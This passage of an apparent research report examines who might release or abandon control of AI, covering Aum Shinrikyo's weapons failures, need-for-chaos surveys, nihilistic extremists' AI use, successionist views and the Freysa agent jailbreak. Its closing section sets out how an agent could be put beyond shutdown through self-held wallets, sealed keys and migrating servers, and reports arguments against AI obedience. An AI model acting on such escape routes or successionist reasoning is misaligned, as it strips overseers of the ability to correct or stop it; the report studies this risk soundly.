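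Aum's science ministry had more than 300 members. The minister, Hideo Murai, was a physicist who had done research at Kobe Steel. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme, had studied viruses as a graduate student at Kyoto University, and Masami Tsuchiya, the chief chemist, held a master's degree from Tsukuba. Some of Aum's projects were far-fetched. It sent people to Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to look for plans for an earthquake machine, and bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium for a bomb.

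Aum also recruited inside the institutions that might have stopped it. Former Aum members told the Senate staff that about 100 current or former service members from Japan's armed forces had joined, while the armed forces admitted to 20.

Aum's best-known software work came after the Tokyo attack, when many of its leaders were already in prison. *From Sarin to Software* (Wehrfritz, 2000) reported that police had linked five software firms, known as the M Group, to Aum, and suspected its followers of having written programs for more than 90 companies and government bodies. The first known contracts dated from 1996. One such firm's customers included the Defense Agency and the ministries of construction, education and posts, according to The Japan Times' *State agencies did business with Aum company* (2000). The newspaper's *Agencies examine software supplied by Aum-linked firms* (2000) reported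 that the army then held back a new communications system because developers had left its firewall open to intrusion. A Reuters story collected in CESNUR's *Aum Shinri-kyo and Related Controversies* cited Japanese media reports that software Aum had written for the police gave the sect classified data on about 150 patrol cars, some of them unmarked. A later count, also collected by CESNUR, raised the number of customers to 190.

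These reports describe income and access to data, but no sabotage. Still, within about three years of gassing the Tokyo subway, Aum was writing software for the police and the military, apparently because its firms charged little and the customers did not know who owned them.

### From botulinum to the Tokyo subway

In its 1990 campaign, Aum targeted two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Danzig and colleagues calculate from members' recollections that Aum produced about 450 tonnes of liquid for the attacks, though Bleek suspects this figure is too high. The liquid harmed nobody. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards. Neither the police nor the public noticed the attacks.

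That autumn police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. Aum expected a raid to follow and dismantled its weapons facilities. It resumed weapons work in 1992, this time with anthrax, and in 1993 released material from the roof of its own building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained of the smell, and some birds and pets may have died. The police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The bacteria were a harmless strain used in vaccines.

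The number of attacks in 1990 depends on what counts as an attack. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, took part in the programme and later wrote to Danzig from prison. He pointed out that the events of that year could count as 20 to 40 attacks, as one series, or as none, since the liquid contained no working toxin.

Aum did manage to kill people with sarin. The first chemical attack on Nakagawa's list is a failed attempt on Daisaku Ikeda, the leader of a rival religious movement, in November 1993. In May 1994, according to Japan's Ministry of Justice, senior followers poisoned a lawyer who was helping Aum's victims. On the night of 27 June 1994, Aum released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges who were hearing a case against it. According to *Study*, a Fox News story about the CNAS findings, the wind shifted, so the judges survived and people in a nearby apartment building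 died.

By March 1995 Aum knew that the police were preparing to raid its premises. According to the Senate staff, Aum's recruits in the armed forces had warned the group. On the morning of 20 March, five members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, largely to disrupt the raid.

By the latest figures, the Matsumoto and Tokyo attacks killed 22 people. Published death tolls differ, partly because some victims died of their injuries long afterwards. For Matsumoto, older sources give seven dead and later ones give eight, because one victim died in 2008. For Tokyo, news reports from the time give 12, Danzig and colleagues give 13, and more recent counts give 14. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) gives a combined total of 20, which fits either 12 deaths in Tokyo and eight in Matsumoto, or 13 and seven.

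Estimates of the number injured vary much more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* cites a State Department figure of about 6,000 people who sought medical attention after the Tokyo attack, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which published Bleek's brief, counts 1,039 injured. Many of the 6,000 were probably frightened or only mildly affected.

### Why did a rich and determined group mostly fail?

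Asahara had ordered the construction of a plant that could make two tonnes of sarin a day. The Ministry of Justice describes the plant as nearly complete and in operation, but Danzig and colleagues conclude in the second edition of their report that it never reached factory production and that Aum's sarin came from its laboratories. Nakagawa believed that the group would have managed mass production with a few more years.

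Danzig's team traces much of the failure to secrecy. Aum made things it could have bought because it feared that purchases would lead the police to it. It also couldn't advertise for a bacteriologist, so it had to choose from the believers it already trusted. It put Endo in charge of the biological programme, although he had studied viruses and had little practical experience with bacteria.

Aum's hierarchy made its technical problems worse. Endo held a high rank because of his religious standing and his success at raising money, so his programme survived repeated failures. Tsuchiya knew far more chemistry than his superiors but had almost no authority. When he objected in April 1994 that they had chosen an inferior way of making sarin, Murai scolded him severely, and Aum kept the method.

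Aum also struggled to learn what had gone wrong. When an attack hurt nobody, Endo blamed the equipment and others blamed the bacteria, and Aum could not ask an outsider to judge between them. Tests on mice didn't settle it, because a few mice died and nobody knew why. According to Global Security Newswire, leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to win Asahara's favour. Asahara demanded attacks at short notice. Builders rushed the sarin plant, its pipes leaked, and in July 1994 a reactor overflowed and sent toxic liquid outside the building.

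The police did little to stop any of this. They found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' home after the family vanished and still barely investigated the group. Yet even occasional police activity greatly disrupted the group. Aum lost its first facilities because of the arrests of 1990. A few months before the Tokyo attack, it threw away purer sarin for fear of discovery, and Danzig judges that this sarin would have made the attack much deadlier. The raid planned for March 1995 then prompted Aum to attack before it was ready. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure may not deter such a group but can still seriously damage its programme.

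Aum's record can be read as reassuring or alarming. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argues that Aum had money, motivation and dedicated staff but still fell well short of what a mass-casualty biological attack requires. Bleek agrees, and adds that Aum faced so many obstacles that if it had overcome one, it would probably have been stuck at the next. Asahara came to believe that Americans had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting their time. Danzig and colleagues emphasise that Aum kept trying, changed its approach after each failure and eventually found a weapon that killed people. They compare the risk from such groups to Russian roulette, in which several harmless clicks are little evidence that the next chamber is empty.

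Aum's biological programme was nowhere near success after five years, but its chemical programme could have killed far more people if a few decisions had gone differently. As Danzig explained when the report came out, a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes a feel that comes only from practice.

### Would AI have made Aum more dangerous?

Aum wanted weapons it could direct. It targeted judges, critics and rivals, tried to keep its own people out of danger, and planned to rule afterwards. Because it planned this way, it would have wanted an obedient AI.

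Aum might not have taken much care to make sure its AI was under control. Accidents in its laboratories exposed members to sarin several times, and Danzig and colleagues found no sign that this changed the programme. Asahara would have based his estimate of how much a safety measure would help (q in the adoption condition) on reports from subordinates who exaggerated their successes and had seen what happened to people who disagreed. A junior programmer who doubted that the AI was under control would have been in Tsuchiya's position. It is also hard to tell whether an AI will obey in untested conditions, much as it is hard to tell whether a tank of yellow liquid is poisonous. A group can therefore have selfish reasons to want a controllable AI and still develop it recklessly.

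A group like Aum could use somebody else's AI as an adviser sooner than it could build its own. Secrecy prevented Aum from getting a second opinion, and an AI without misuse safeguards could have given one at no risk of betrayal. In 1990 it might have told the leaders that their product was worthless, saving them years or persuading them to switch to chemical weapons sooner. This is probably the strongest reason to think a modern Aum would be more dangerous than the original.

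Other failures would have been harder to fix. Bleek emphasises tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully put into words, like balancing on a bicycle. An AI could coach a beginner through many mistakes, but somebody would still have to do the work and accurately describe what was happening. It is also unclear whether Aum would have taken good advice, since it already had a capable chemist and overruled him. Asahara might have trusted a machine more than a low-ranking disciple, or Murai might have ignored it whenever it contradicted him. The history gives little basis for judging which is more likely.

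### How common are groups like Aum?

The nearest parallel is a 1972 plot in Chicago. Two college students formed R.I.S.E., a group that planned to kill most of humanity with disease and have a few inoculated survivors repopulate the earth. Recruits went to the police, who arrested the pair before they could attack anyone. Like Aum's leaders, the students planned to survive, so they too would have had reason to fear a weapon they couldn't control.

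R.I.S.E. had little money and collapsed as soon as its recruits talked. Aum lasted longer partly because it isolated doubters and killed people who tried to leave. A planner whose AI could do the work of recruits would have fewer people to keep quiet, which might matter as much as any technical help the AI gave.

These cases are too few to give a precise rate. If Aum is the only group in fifty years to have combined an apocalyptic aim with serious resources, and such groups appear at random at a constant rate, the obvious estimate is one every fifty years. But with a single event, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly one every 2,000 years to one every nine years. Even this range assumes that nobody has missed a case, and the police completely missed Aum's own attacks in 1990.

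## How many people welcome chaos, and what have they done with AI?

Groups like Aum are very rare, but wanting to see society destroyed may not be. In surveys, a large minority of Americans agree with statements about tearing society down. Someone who wanted to set an AI loose might not need Aum's money or its science ministry of 300 people, so it matters how many people sincerely want this kind of destruction and what they have done about it.

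### The need for chaos

The best-known measure of these wishes came from research on online rumours. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Chaos Theory*, the political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux concluded that some people spread hostile stories because they wanted to cause chaos, not just to help their own party. They called this motive the need for chaos and wrote a questionnaire to measure it.

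The Need for Chaos scale measures how far people agree with statements such as "I think society should be burned to the ground" and "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Another statement describes fantasising about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity, so that a small group can start again. The two Chicago students who founded R.I.S.E. planned something very similar, using disease.

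In the 2018 version of the research, 24% of American respondents agreed that society should be burned to the ground. About 40% agreed with the milder statement that we can't fix our social institutions and need to tear them down and start over. *A Need for Chaos and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors* describes chaotic motivations as having "some hold" in up to 40% of Americans. But somebody who wants a new constitution could sincerely agree with the milder statement without wanting anybody hurt.

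The published version, *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023), draws on eight studies of people living in the United States. People who scored high on the need for chaos were much more willing to share hostile political rumours, even after the researchers allowed for partisanship. The researchers think it arises when people who care a lot about status feel pushed aside by society. Such people want to destroy the political order in the hope of gaining status as it falls.

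Like Asahara, someone who hopes to rise after the collapse would have a lot to lose from an AI that killed everyone, so L in the adoption condition is large. They might still release such an AI by mistake, if they expected it only to topple governments.

High scorers have different aims. In 2021 Arceneaux and colleagues analysed surveys from Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States, and found that some people wanted destruction in order to rebuild. A smaller group scored high throughout and seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake. This smaller group might have little to lose from an uncontrolled AI.

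*Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German* (2026) tested the questionnaire on 817 people and found two underlying factors in their answers, so a single total score may mix two things. It also describes the need for chaos as a mindset that depends partly on circumstances, not a fixed trait. If so, the number of people who welcome chaos could rise or fall considerably within a few years.

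Other researchers have questioned how much the motive explains. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* reports their conclusion that the roles of partisanship and chaos were "perhaps more nuanced" than earlier work suggested. Their study was observational, so it could not show that wanting chaos causes people to share conspiracy theories.

The more serious problem for this report is that people can agree with a survey statement without being committed to it. They may have had a bad week, dislike politicians or be joking. Agreeing with any of the statements also raises the score, so a respondent who ticks "agree" throughout to finish faster scores the same as a committed nihilist. Careless answers distort the small extreme group most. Suppose that 5% of a sample scores very high and that 3% of the sample was joking or not reading. If that 3% all scored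 very high, they would make up more than half of the extreme group. The behaviour that the scale has been best at predicting is a willingness to pass on rumours, which is very different from violence.

Fewer surveys cover human extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. Respondents generally thought that humanity should prevent its own extinction. But most did not see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone and left a few survivors to recover, apparently because they were thinking about the deaths and not about the lost future. The study gives no reason to believe that many people want humanity to end. It also can't be used to estimate how many do, because a sample of a few thousand people is too small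 to measure an attitude that one person in 100,000 might hold.

### What is nihilistic violent extremism?

A much smaller number of people commit violence out of hatred for society, and police forces have recently begun to treat them as a separate category. The FBI calls them nihilistic violent extremists. Its definition, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Subrahmanian, 2026), covers people who commit crimes for political, social or religious goals that come mainly from hating society and wanting it to collapse.

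The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, defines nihilistic violence in almost the opposite way to the FBI. Its definition, given in GNET's *Beyond Extremism* (2026), covers violent acts that lack an ideological motive and come from a misanthropic worldview. So a man who attacks strangers to hasten a race war might meet the FBI's definition but would not meet ISD's.

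The disagreement goes further than these two. PERIL, an American research lab that keeps a database of such crimes, sorts the definitions in use into four families, according to how they treat ideology:

| View of ideology | Who counts as a nihilistic violent extremist | Who uses it, according to PERIL |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | Nobody, because nihilism denies purpose and extremism requires goals | The researcher Clifford |
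| Restrictive | Only people with no detectable ideology | ISD, the UK Home Affairs Committee |
| Conditional | People whose ideology is incoherent, borrowed for its look or added afterwards as an excuse | Europol |
| Inclusive | Anyone who pursues the collapse of society, for whatever reason | The FBI, Canada's federal police |

PERIL places its own definition between the conditional and inclusive ones. According to PERIL, these offenders act whether or not they think doing so will help a movement change anything, and many believe that change is impossible. Violence mainly gives them personal meaning, gratification and notoriety.

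Much of this happens in a loose set of online communities known as the Com. The German research organisation CeMAS divides it into three parts (Manemann, 2026, *Eine neue Herausforderung für die Terrorismusbekämpfung*). One part commits cybercrime, another extorts victims, often sexually, and the third commits violence offline and films or streams it for the others. Groups such as 764, No Lives Matter and Maniac Murder Cult come and go within these networks. ISD advises internet platforms not to treat them as organisations, because they have no fixed structure, use many platforms at once and regroup quickly after bans.

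PERIL had recorded 389 incidents by 6 November 2026. To count, an incident must have led to criminal charges or a court-approved protection order, or be an attack that the perpetrator did not survive. Online talk alone doesn't qualify. But a link to a known group meets the rest of PERIL's criteria, so the total may include people who joined for status or sexual exploitation and gave little thought to the collapse of society.

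Individual motives are also hard to determine. *Mixed, unclear, unstable extremism* (Tibby, 2026) describes people whom the New Zealand police had put in a category for unclear or shifting motives, which overlaps with nihilism but is wider. They shared no motive or pattern of behaviour, only contact with extremist communities online. More than half left the category within twelve months as the police learned more about them.

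### Is it terrorism?

Manemann answered in November 2026 that some cases are, but the phenomenon as a whole is not. He starts with Kai M., a 19-year-old whose case Germany's federal prosecutors took over on 20 August 2026. The prosecutors suspect him of founding and belonging to one terrorist and one criminal association within the Com, and of taking part in crimes that include incitement to murder, arson and sexual violence against children. They say one of the two groups is shaped by far-right ideology and aims to bring down the social order.

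Canada and Britain have gone further and listed Maniac Murder Cult as a terrorist group. But both governments based their decisions largely on its neo-Nazi beliefs, which the restrictive definition excludes. Canada's explanation also mentions nihilism, fear, chaos and the collapse of Western society. The listings therefore do not settle whether violence with no political aim counts as terrorism. PERIL observes that most analysts put nihilistic violence outside traditional terrorism.

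The dispute matters for predicting how these people would use AI. A member who commits violence to impress an online audience needs the audience, the platform and the electricity supply to keep working, and an AI that killed everyone would end all of that. A true believer in collapse might not mind. If PERIL is right that notoriety and gratification are the main motives, most of the people in its database are unlikely to try to end the world deliberately. They could still be reckless about it, because an agent that did something spectacular and frightening would bring its owner a great deal of attention.

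### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. The FBI called the bombing an intentional act of terrorism and said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations".

In June federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park, of Washington State, with sending Bartkus material for the bomb. According to the US Justice Department, Bartkus believed that people should not be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist, and Park shared his views. Prosecutors also said that Bartkus had looked for information about explosives using an AI chat program, citing records from the program. Park died in custody later that month, so the case against him never went to trial.

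The Bartkus case is the clearest known example of someone with anti-life beliefs using an AI chatbot to prepare an attack. It is uncertain how much the chatbot helped, because Bartkus also had a human supplier who shared his beliefs.

If non-existence is best, everyone's death would be good. L might therefore have been zero or negative for Bartkus, making him one of the few known attackers to whom the self-interest argument may not apply. Yet he attacked a single building with an old kind of weapon and used AI to look up information, so he was closer to a planner than to a releaser. Officials have not described any attempt by him to release an AI.

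### What extremists use AI for

VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) lists Palm Springs among four attacks with documented use of AI. The others were in Las Vegas, at Florida State University and in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. The article introduces a longer report by VOX-Pol, a research network on online extremism, and the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works with governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. The report compares jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic networks.

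All four used AI to make and edit images and videos, but for different purposes. Jihadists favoured lions, horses and masked fighters. They avoided gore, which might have alerted moderators, and human faces, which their doctrine forbids them to depict. The extreme right turned mass murderers into jokes, for example by showing the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch riding a child's pink bicycle. Some of these pictures got thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok. Nihilistic communities shared crude AI-made memes.

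In a companion article, *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) point out that much of this material escapes moderation because the rules target weapons, explicit incitement and well-known slogans. A depiction of a murderer on a pink bicycle, for example, contains none of these. They want developers to test their models against the habits of particular movements instead of a general category of extremist content.

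Many militants and sympathisers already use generative AI to make or spread propaganda, according to the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague. Using it to plan attacks is less common but no longer exceptional. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) identifies at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that had involved generative AI since the beginning of 2025, or about one every two months. The count covers only publicly known cases, so it would miss a plotter whose chat history nobody recovered.

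ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan, then stabbed three female classmates in May 2025. The man behind the Las Vegas explosion in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosives and how to avoid the police.

Organised groups use chatbots too. Antonia Juelich interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, and argues in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the group has made AI part of its fighting and daily routine. In one of her stories, retold in The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, fighters from a Boko Haram faction used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that they could jump over trenches. Eighteen died while practising, and eight made the jump.

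Juelich adds that some former members said the group had once considered weapons that could kill on a mass scale, although its use of AI "remains conventional".

Subrahmanian, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, expects AI to change attack planning gradually. Much of the information was already online, and AI mostly organises it, adapts it to the user and suggests what to try next. Attackers still panic, make mistakes and run out of money. He therefore predicts that low-level attackers will become modestly more competent and that sophisticated attacks won't increase much. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, similarly finds limited evidence that generative AI has changed the nature of terrorism.

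Safeguards have been weak so far. ICCT cites a test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism in which a third of 27 AI models gave answers that would help a terrorist. Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generating models on the sharing site Hugging Face on 26 May 2026. An extremist could download and adapt any of them, and would need only one that is useful for planning, though most surely aren't.

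In all of these cases, the extremist wanted an AI that did as it was told, as the self-interest argument predicts.

### Has anyone tried to let an AI loose?

Extremists have used AI to make pictures, translate, find recruits, raise money by fraud and plan attacks. There seems to be no public evidence that any of them has built an autonomous AI to cause havoc or deliberately released one. The closest case is ChaosGPT, which its user may have meant as a stunt.

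This absence is weaker evidence than it looks. ICCT searched for violent plots, and PERIL records crimes that reached a court or ended in the attacker's death. Neither would include someone who told an agent to destroy the world and gave up when it failed. We know about ChaosGPT because its user publicised it. Other people may well have tried the same thing in private, and nobody else would have noticed, given what agents could do in 2023.

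The nihilistic networks also include people with relevant skills. Neves (2026) reports in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms* that cybercriminals rather than extremists are behind the most sophisticated harmful uses of AI, but that the boundary between the two groups is eroding. In the Com, cybercriminals and extremists already belong to the same communities, and someone who can run a hacking agent for profit could also run one to get attention.

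### From wishes to acts

By a rough calculation, destructive wishes seldom lead to crimes. If 24% of the roughly 265 million adults in the United States would tell a survey that society should be burned to the ground, that is about 64 million people. Even if all 389 of PERIL's incidents had happened there, that would be one incident for roughly every 160,000 of them. Most of those incidents were not attempts at mass killing, let alone at ending the world. The survey figure is therefore nearly useless for predicting who will try to release a dangerous AI.

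The record of terrorist weapons is also reassuring. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) describes how the fear of terrorists with such weapons preoccupied the Bush administration after the September 2001 attacks. In the years that followed, terrorists experimented only with crude versions that killed few people. Subrahmanian attributes this partly to motive, because most terrorist groups have supporters they don't want to harm and care more about political change than about killing many people. He considers nihilists and cults the bigger danger because they have no such supporters to lose.

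But both records come from a world in which mass killing took a lot of effort, and AI may reduce that effort. Suppose that 10,000 people sincerely want to kill everyone, and that one in 100,000 of them has the skill, money and patience to make a serious attempt. The expected number of capable attackers is then 0.1, and decades could pass without one. If better tools raised the share to one in 100, the expected number would be 100, even though nobody had become more hateful. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the future could be dangerous even if such attacks were rare in the past.

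Lower effort would also change who could attempt an attack. Aum needed years, a large income and an organisation, and the people capable of building that organisation had plans for afterwards. A weapon that one person could prepare in a weekend would be available to people with no plans at all. The self-interest argument has relied on this link between competence and having something to live for, though people who make the argument usually don't mention it.

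A good objection is that many ways of killing strangers already take little effort, and hardly anyone uses them. If effort were the main obstacle, attacks with cars and kitchen knives would be far more common. Most people who say they want to watch society burn don't want to hurt anyone in front of them, or don't want to die or go to prison, and better AI will not change that.

The objection is strong for stabbings but weaker for releasing an AI, because an attacker can type an instruction without facing a victim or leaving home. The attempt can begin as a joke. Someone who expects it to fail may try it out of curiosity, and can try again with every new model. One success could also inspire others, so these acts may come in clusters instead of at a steady rate. PERIL includes a separate criterion for crimes inspired by earlier nihilistic attackers.

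How much effort AI has saved would-be attackers so far is disputed. Subrahmanian stresses that biology is messy and that the need for practical skill, equipment and materials still holds them back. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. It examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to one, and makes nine falsifiable predictions.

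## Who would give up control of AI on principle?

Some people who aren't hostile to humans would still give up control of AI, because they think intelligence matters more than the species that has it and that humans have no special right to stay in charge forever. Unlike violent nihilists, they make their case in lectures and interviews, and some have spent decades building AI.

### Sutton, Schmidhuber and Page

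Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In 2025 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI succession is inevitable, and gave an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
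2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will pass either to AI or to humans who have used AI to augment themselves. The second possibility makes his conclusion much weaker than "AI will replace us".

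The first and last steps of Sutton's argument are the doubtful ones. Countries agreed to ban biological weapons without a world government, though the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty, which somewhat supports Sutton's case. And the most intelligent people don't usually run the world, although a superintelligence might be so much more intelligent than any person that we can learn little from this.

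Patel accepted all four steps but did not share Sutton's cheerfulness about them. He said that a future generation of Nazis would be human too, and nobody would be comfortable handing power to them. Sutton replied that most people have never had much say over who controls nuclear weapons or governments. He thinks the world today is "pretty bad", so he is open to change, and he does not want humans to feel entitled to the future just because they got here first. He also said that any change should be voluntary.

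Sutton has gone further elsewhere. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* describes a Wall Street Journal essay in which Sutton compared AI to a child and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn the child off. If humans were keeping the universe from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. The headline is unfair to Sutton, because he says these things openly and seems untroubled by the idea that humans may not last, which is different from hoping that they die.

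Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratories in Munich and Switzerland developed a type of neural network that Google later used for speech recognition on Android phones. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, from about 2017, he said he had been trying since the 1980s to build something that could replace him. He considers this the natural next step for mankind and is delighted to be part of it. He isn't worried, apparently because he expects AIs to go into space for resources, since most matter and energy lies outside the Earth's biosphere, and eventually to colonise the Milky Way. But they would start on Earth, and if they needed factories and power stations to get into space, they might leave little of the planet for humans.

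The views of Larry Page, the co-founder and former chief executive of Google, are harder to establish because the accounts of them come from other people. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that Page had called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk also testified that when he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*).

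Musk is the only source for the remark about extinction, and he had a reason to tell the story this way, since he was accusing OpenAI of betraying its founding mission and claimed that it existed because of this quarrel. But the physicist Max Tegmark supports his account of Page's general view. Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Musk's birthday party that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* adds that Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds.

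### Inevitable, acceptable or worth hastening?

These men make three claims that people often confuse: that succession is inevitable, that it is acceptable, and that it should happen sooner. A person can think it inevitable and still dread it, as most of us dread death, or think it acceptable without wanting it sooner.

| | Is succession inevitable? | Is it acceptable? | Should we hasten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
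| Sutton | Yes, to AI or augmented humans | Yes, though some outcomes would be bad | Wants people to embrace it, but voluntarily |
| Schmidhuber | Yes | Yes, and wonderful | Has worked towards it since the 1980s |
| Page, as others report | Called it natural | Yes, and by Musk's account even if humans die out | Opposed restraining digital minds |

Some people in the industry hold only the first claim. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes a man who builds AI at one of the big labs and expects a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told her, but he saw no other option and was more afraid that everyone would die. Musk may have moved towards the second claim since his quarrel with Page. Teslo quotes him describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program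 that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

Each claim changes a different variable in the adoption condition, u + qL > c. Someone who thinks succession is inevitable may expect safety measures to make little difference, so q is low. They may then refuse to adopt one even if they are terrified of losing control. For someone who finds succession acceptable, L is close to zero.

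For someone who values an AI's independence, L is negative. If L is −200 and a measure lowers the chance of the AI escaping control by ten percentage points, qL is −20. If the measure adds nothing to the AI's usefulness, this person will refuse it even when it is free.

Someone who believes in AI independence might still accept control measures for business reasons. If customers would pay 30 units more for a more obedient AI, u + qL is 10, and the believer adopts any measure that costs less. So someone can sincerely look forward to AI independence and still work on making chatbots follow instructions.

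### Wanting a particular kind of successor

Many advocates would accept only certain kinds of AI. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, organises events about what he calls a "worthy successor". According to a WIRED report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, he defines this as an intelligence so powerful and wise that you would gladly let it decide the future of life in humanity's place. An AI that covered the planet in server farms and thought about nothing interesting would presumably not qualify.

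Suppose Faggella, or someone like him, values a worthy successor at 300 units and counts an unworthy one as a loss of 1,000. If an AI that escaped today had a 20% chance of being worthy, the expected value of its escape would be 0.2 × 300 − 0.8 × 1,000, or −740. L is therefore 740, not much less than the dictator's 1,000, and a control measure that lowered the risk of escape by ten percentage points would be worth 74 units. Escape would have a positive expected value only if the AI's chance of being worthy exceeded about 77%.

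This kind of successionist needs alignment techniques at least as much as an ordinary company does, because choosing a successor's values requires being able to shape them, but they don't want permanent control. They resemble the omnicidal planner in this respect, who needs an AI to adopt a goal but has little use for an off switch afterwards. The successionist could also be wrong about the 77%. An AI that behaves wisely during testing may behave differently later, and by then they would have given up the means of correcting it.

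Sutton seems less choosy. When Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone could agree on. But his own principle that change should be voluntary is a strong argument against releasing an unstoppable AI, since billions of people would have had no chance to agree to it. If he means it, he would not release such an AI.

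### Freeing AI for its own sake

Another reason to give up control is that the AI itself might have a claim to freedom. Sutton argued in a talk, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that it would be unethical for humans to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. On this view, an AI's escape could be good even if the AI did nothing impressive afterwards, just as a prisoner's release can be.

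A few people already campaign for AI rights. The United Foundation of AI Rights, which a Texas businessman set up with his chatbot, wants to protect AIs from deletion and "forced obedience". Humans could keep a good deal of control over AIs without being cruel to them or deleting them, but not without requiring them to obey.

Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, makes a practical case for letting AIs set their own goals. He says that AIs that can't do this will never become as smart as those that can, and compares it to how babies learn by inventing their own experiments. If he is right, some control measures have a negative u, because they make the AI worse at its job. But an AI can choose its own experiments without choosing its ultimate purpose or escaping control, just as scientists can decide what to investigate while their university keeps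 the power to dismiss them.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

An AI agent needs a model to think with, a computer to run on and money to pay for both. To make one that nobody can stop, a developer has to remove human control over all three.

Money is the easiest thing for an AI agent to get, because it can hold cryptocurrency without a bank account. The best-known agent to do so is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey built in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. It then promoted a joke cryptocurrency that a stranger had created, and the coins people gave it were soon worth far more than Andreessen's gift. However, Ayrey chose which of its posts to publish and looked after its wallet, so the agent was not independent.

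A developer can lock himself out of an agent's wallet by generating its secret key inside a sealed part of a processor that even the computer's owner can't read. The motive is often to attract customers and has little to do with AI independence. People who send money to an agent want to know that its creator can't steal it. In the adoption condition, a measure that restored the creator's control would therefore have a negative u, even for a creator who would hate to see the agent misbehave.

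Early AI agents were bad at protecting their money. In November 2024, the developers of an agent called Freysa told it never to give away its funds and invited the public to pay for a chance to persuade it otherwise. After 481 failed attempts, someone got about $47,000 by convincing it that its tool for sending money was for receiving it.

The computer and the model are harder to put out of human reach. A hosting company can turn off an agent's rented server, and if the agent uses a commercial model, as ChaosGPT did, the model's owner can cut off its access. An agent that ran an open-weight model on several rented computers and moved whenever one shut down would be much harder to stop, though it would still have to earn or steal the rent. Agents can now break into other people's systems. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*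 (2026) mentions one example, the hundreds of OpenAI test agents that went rogue in July 2026. People who have deliberately given up control over an agent have so far used much weaker systems than those. That may change, because they can switch to a better open-weight model whenever one is released.

### The dispute of November 2026

In October 2026 Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. According to the Crimson, he said people in the industry share this view because the change seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good. Ball urged his listeners to reject the consensus. He published the lecture in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own.

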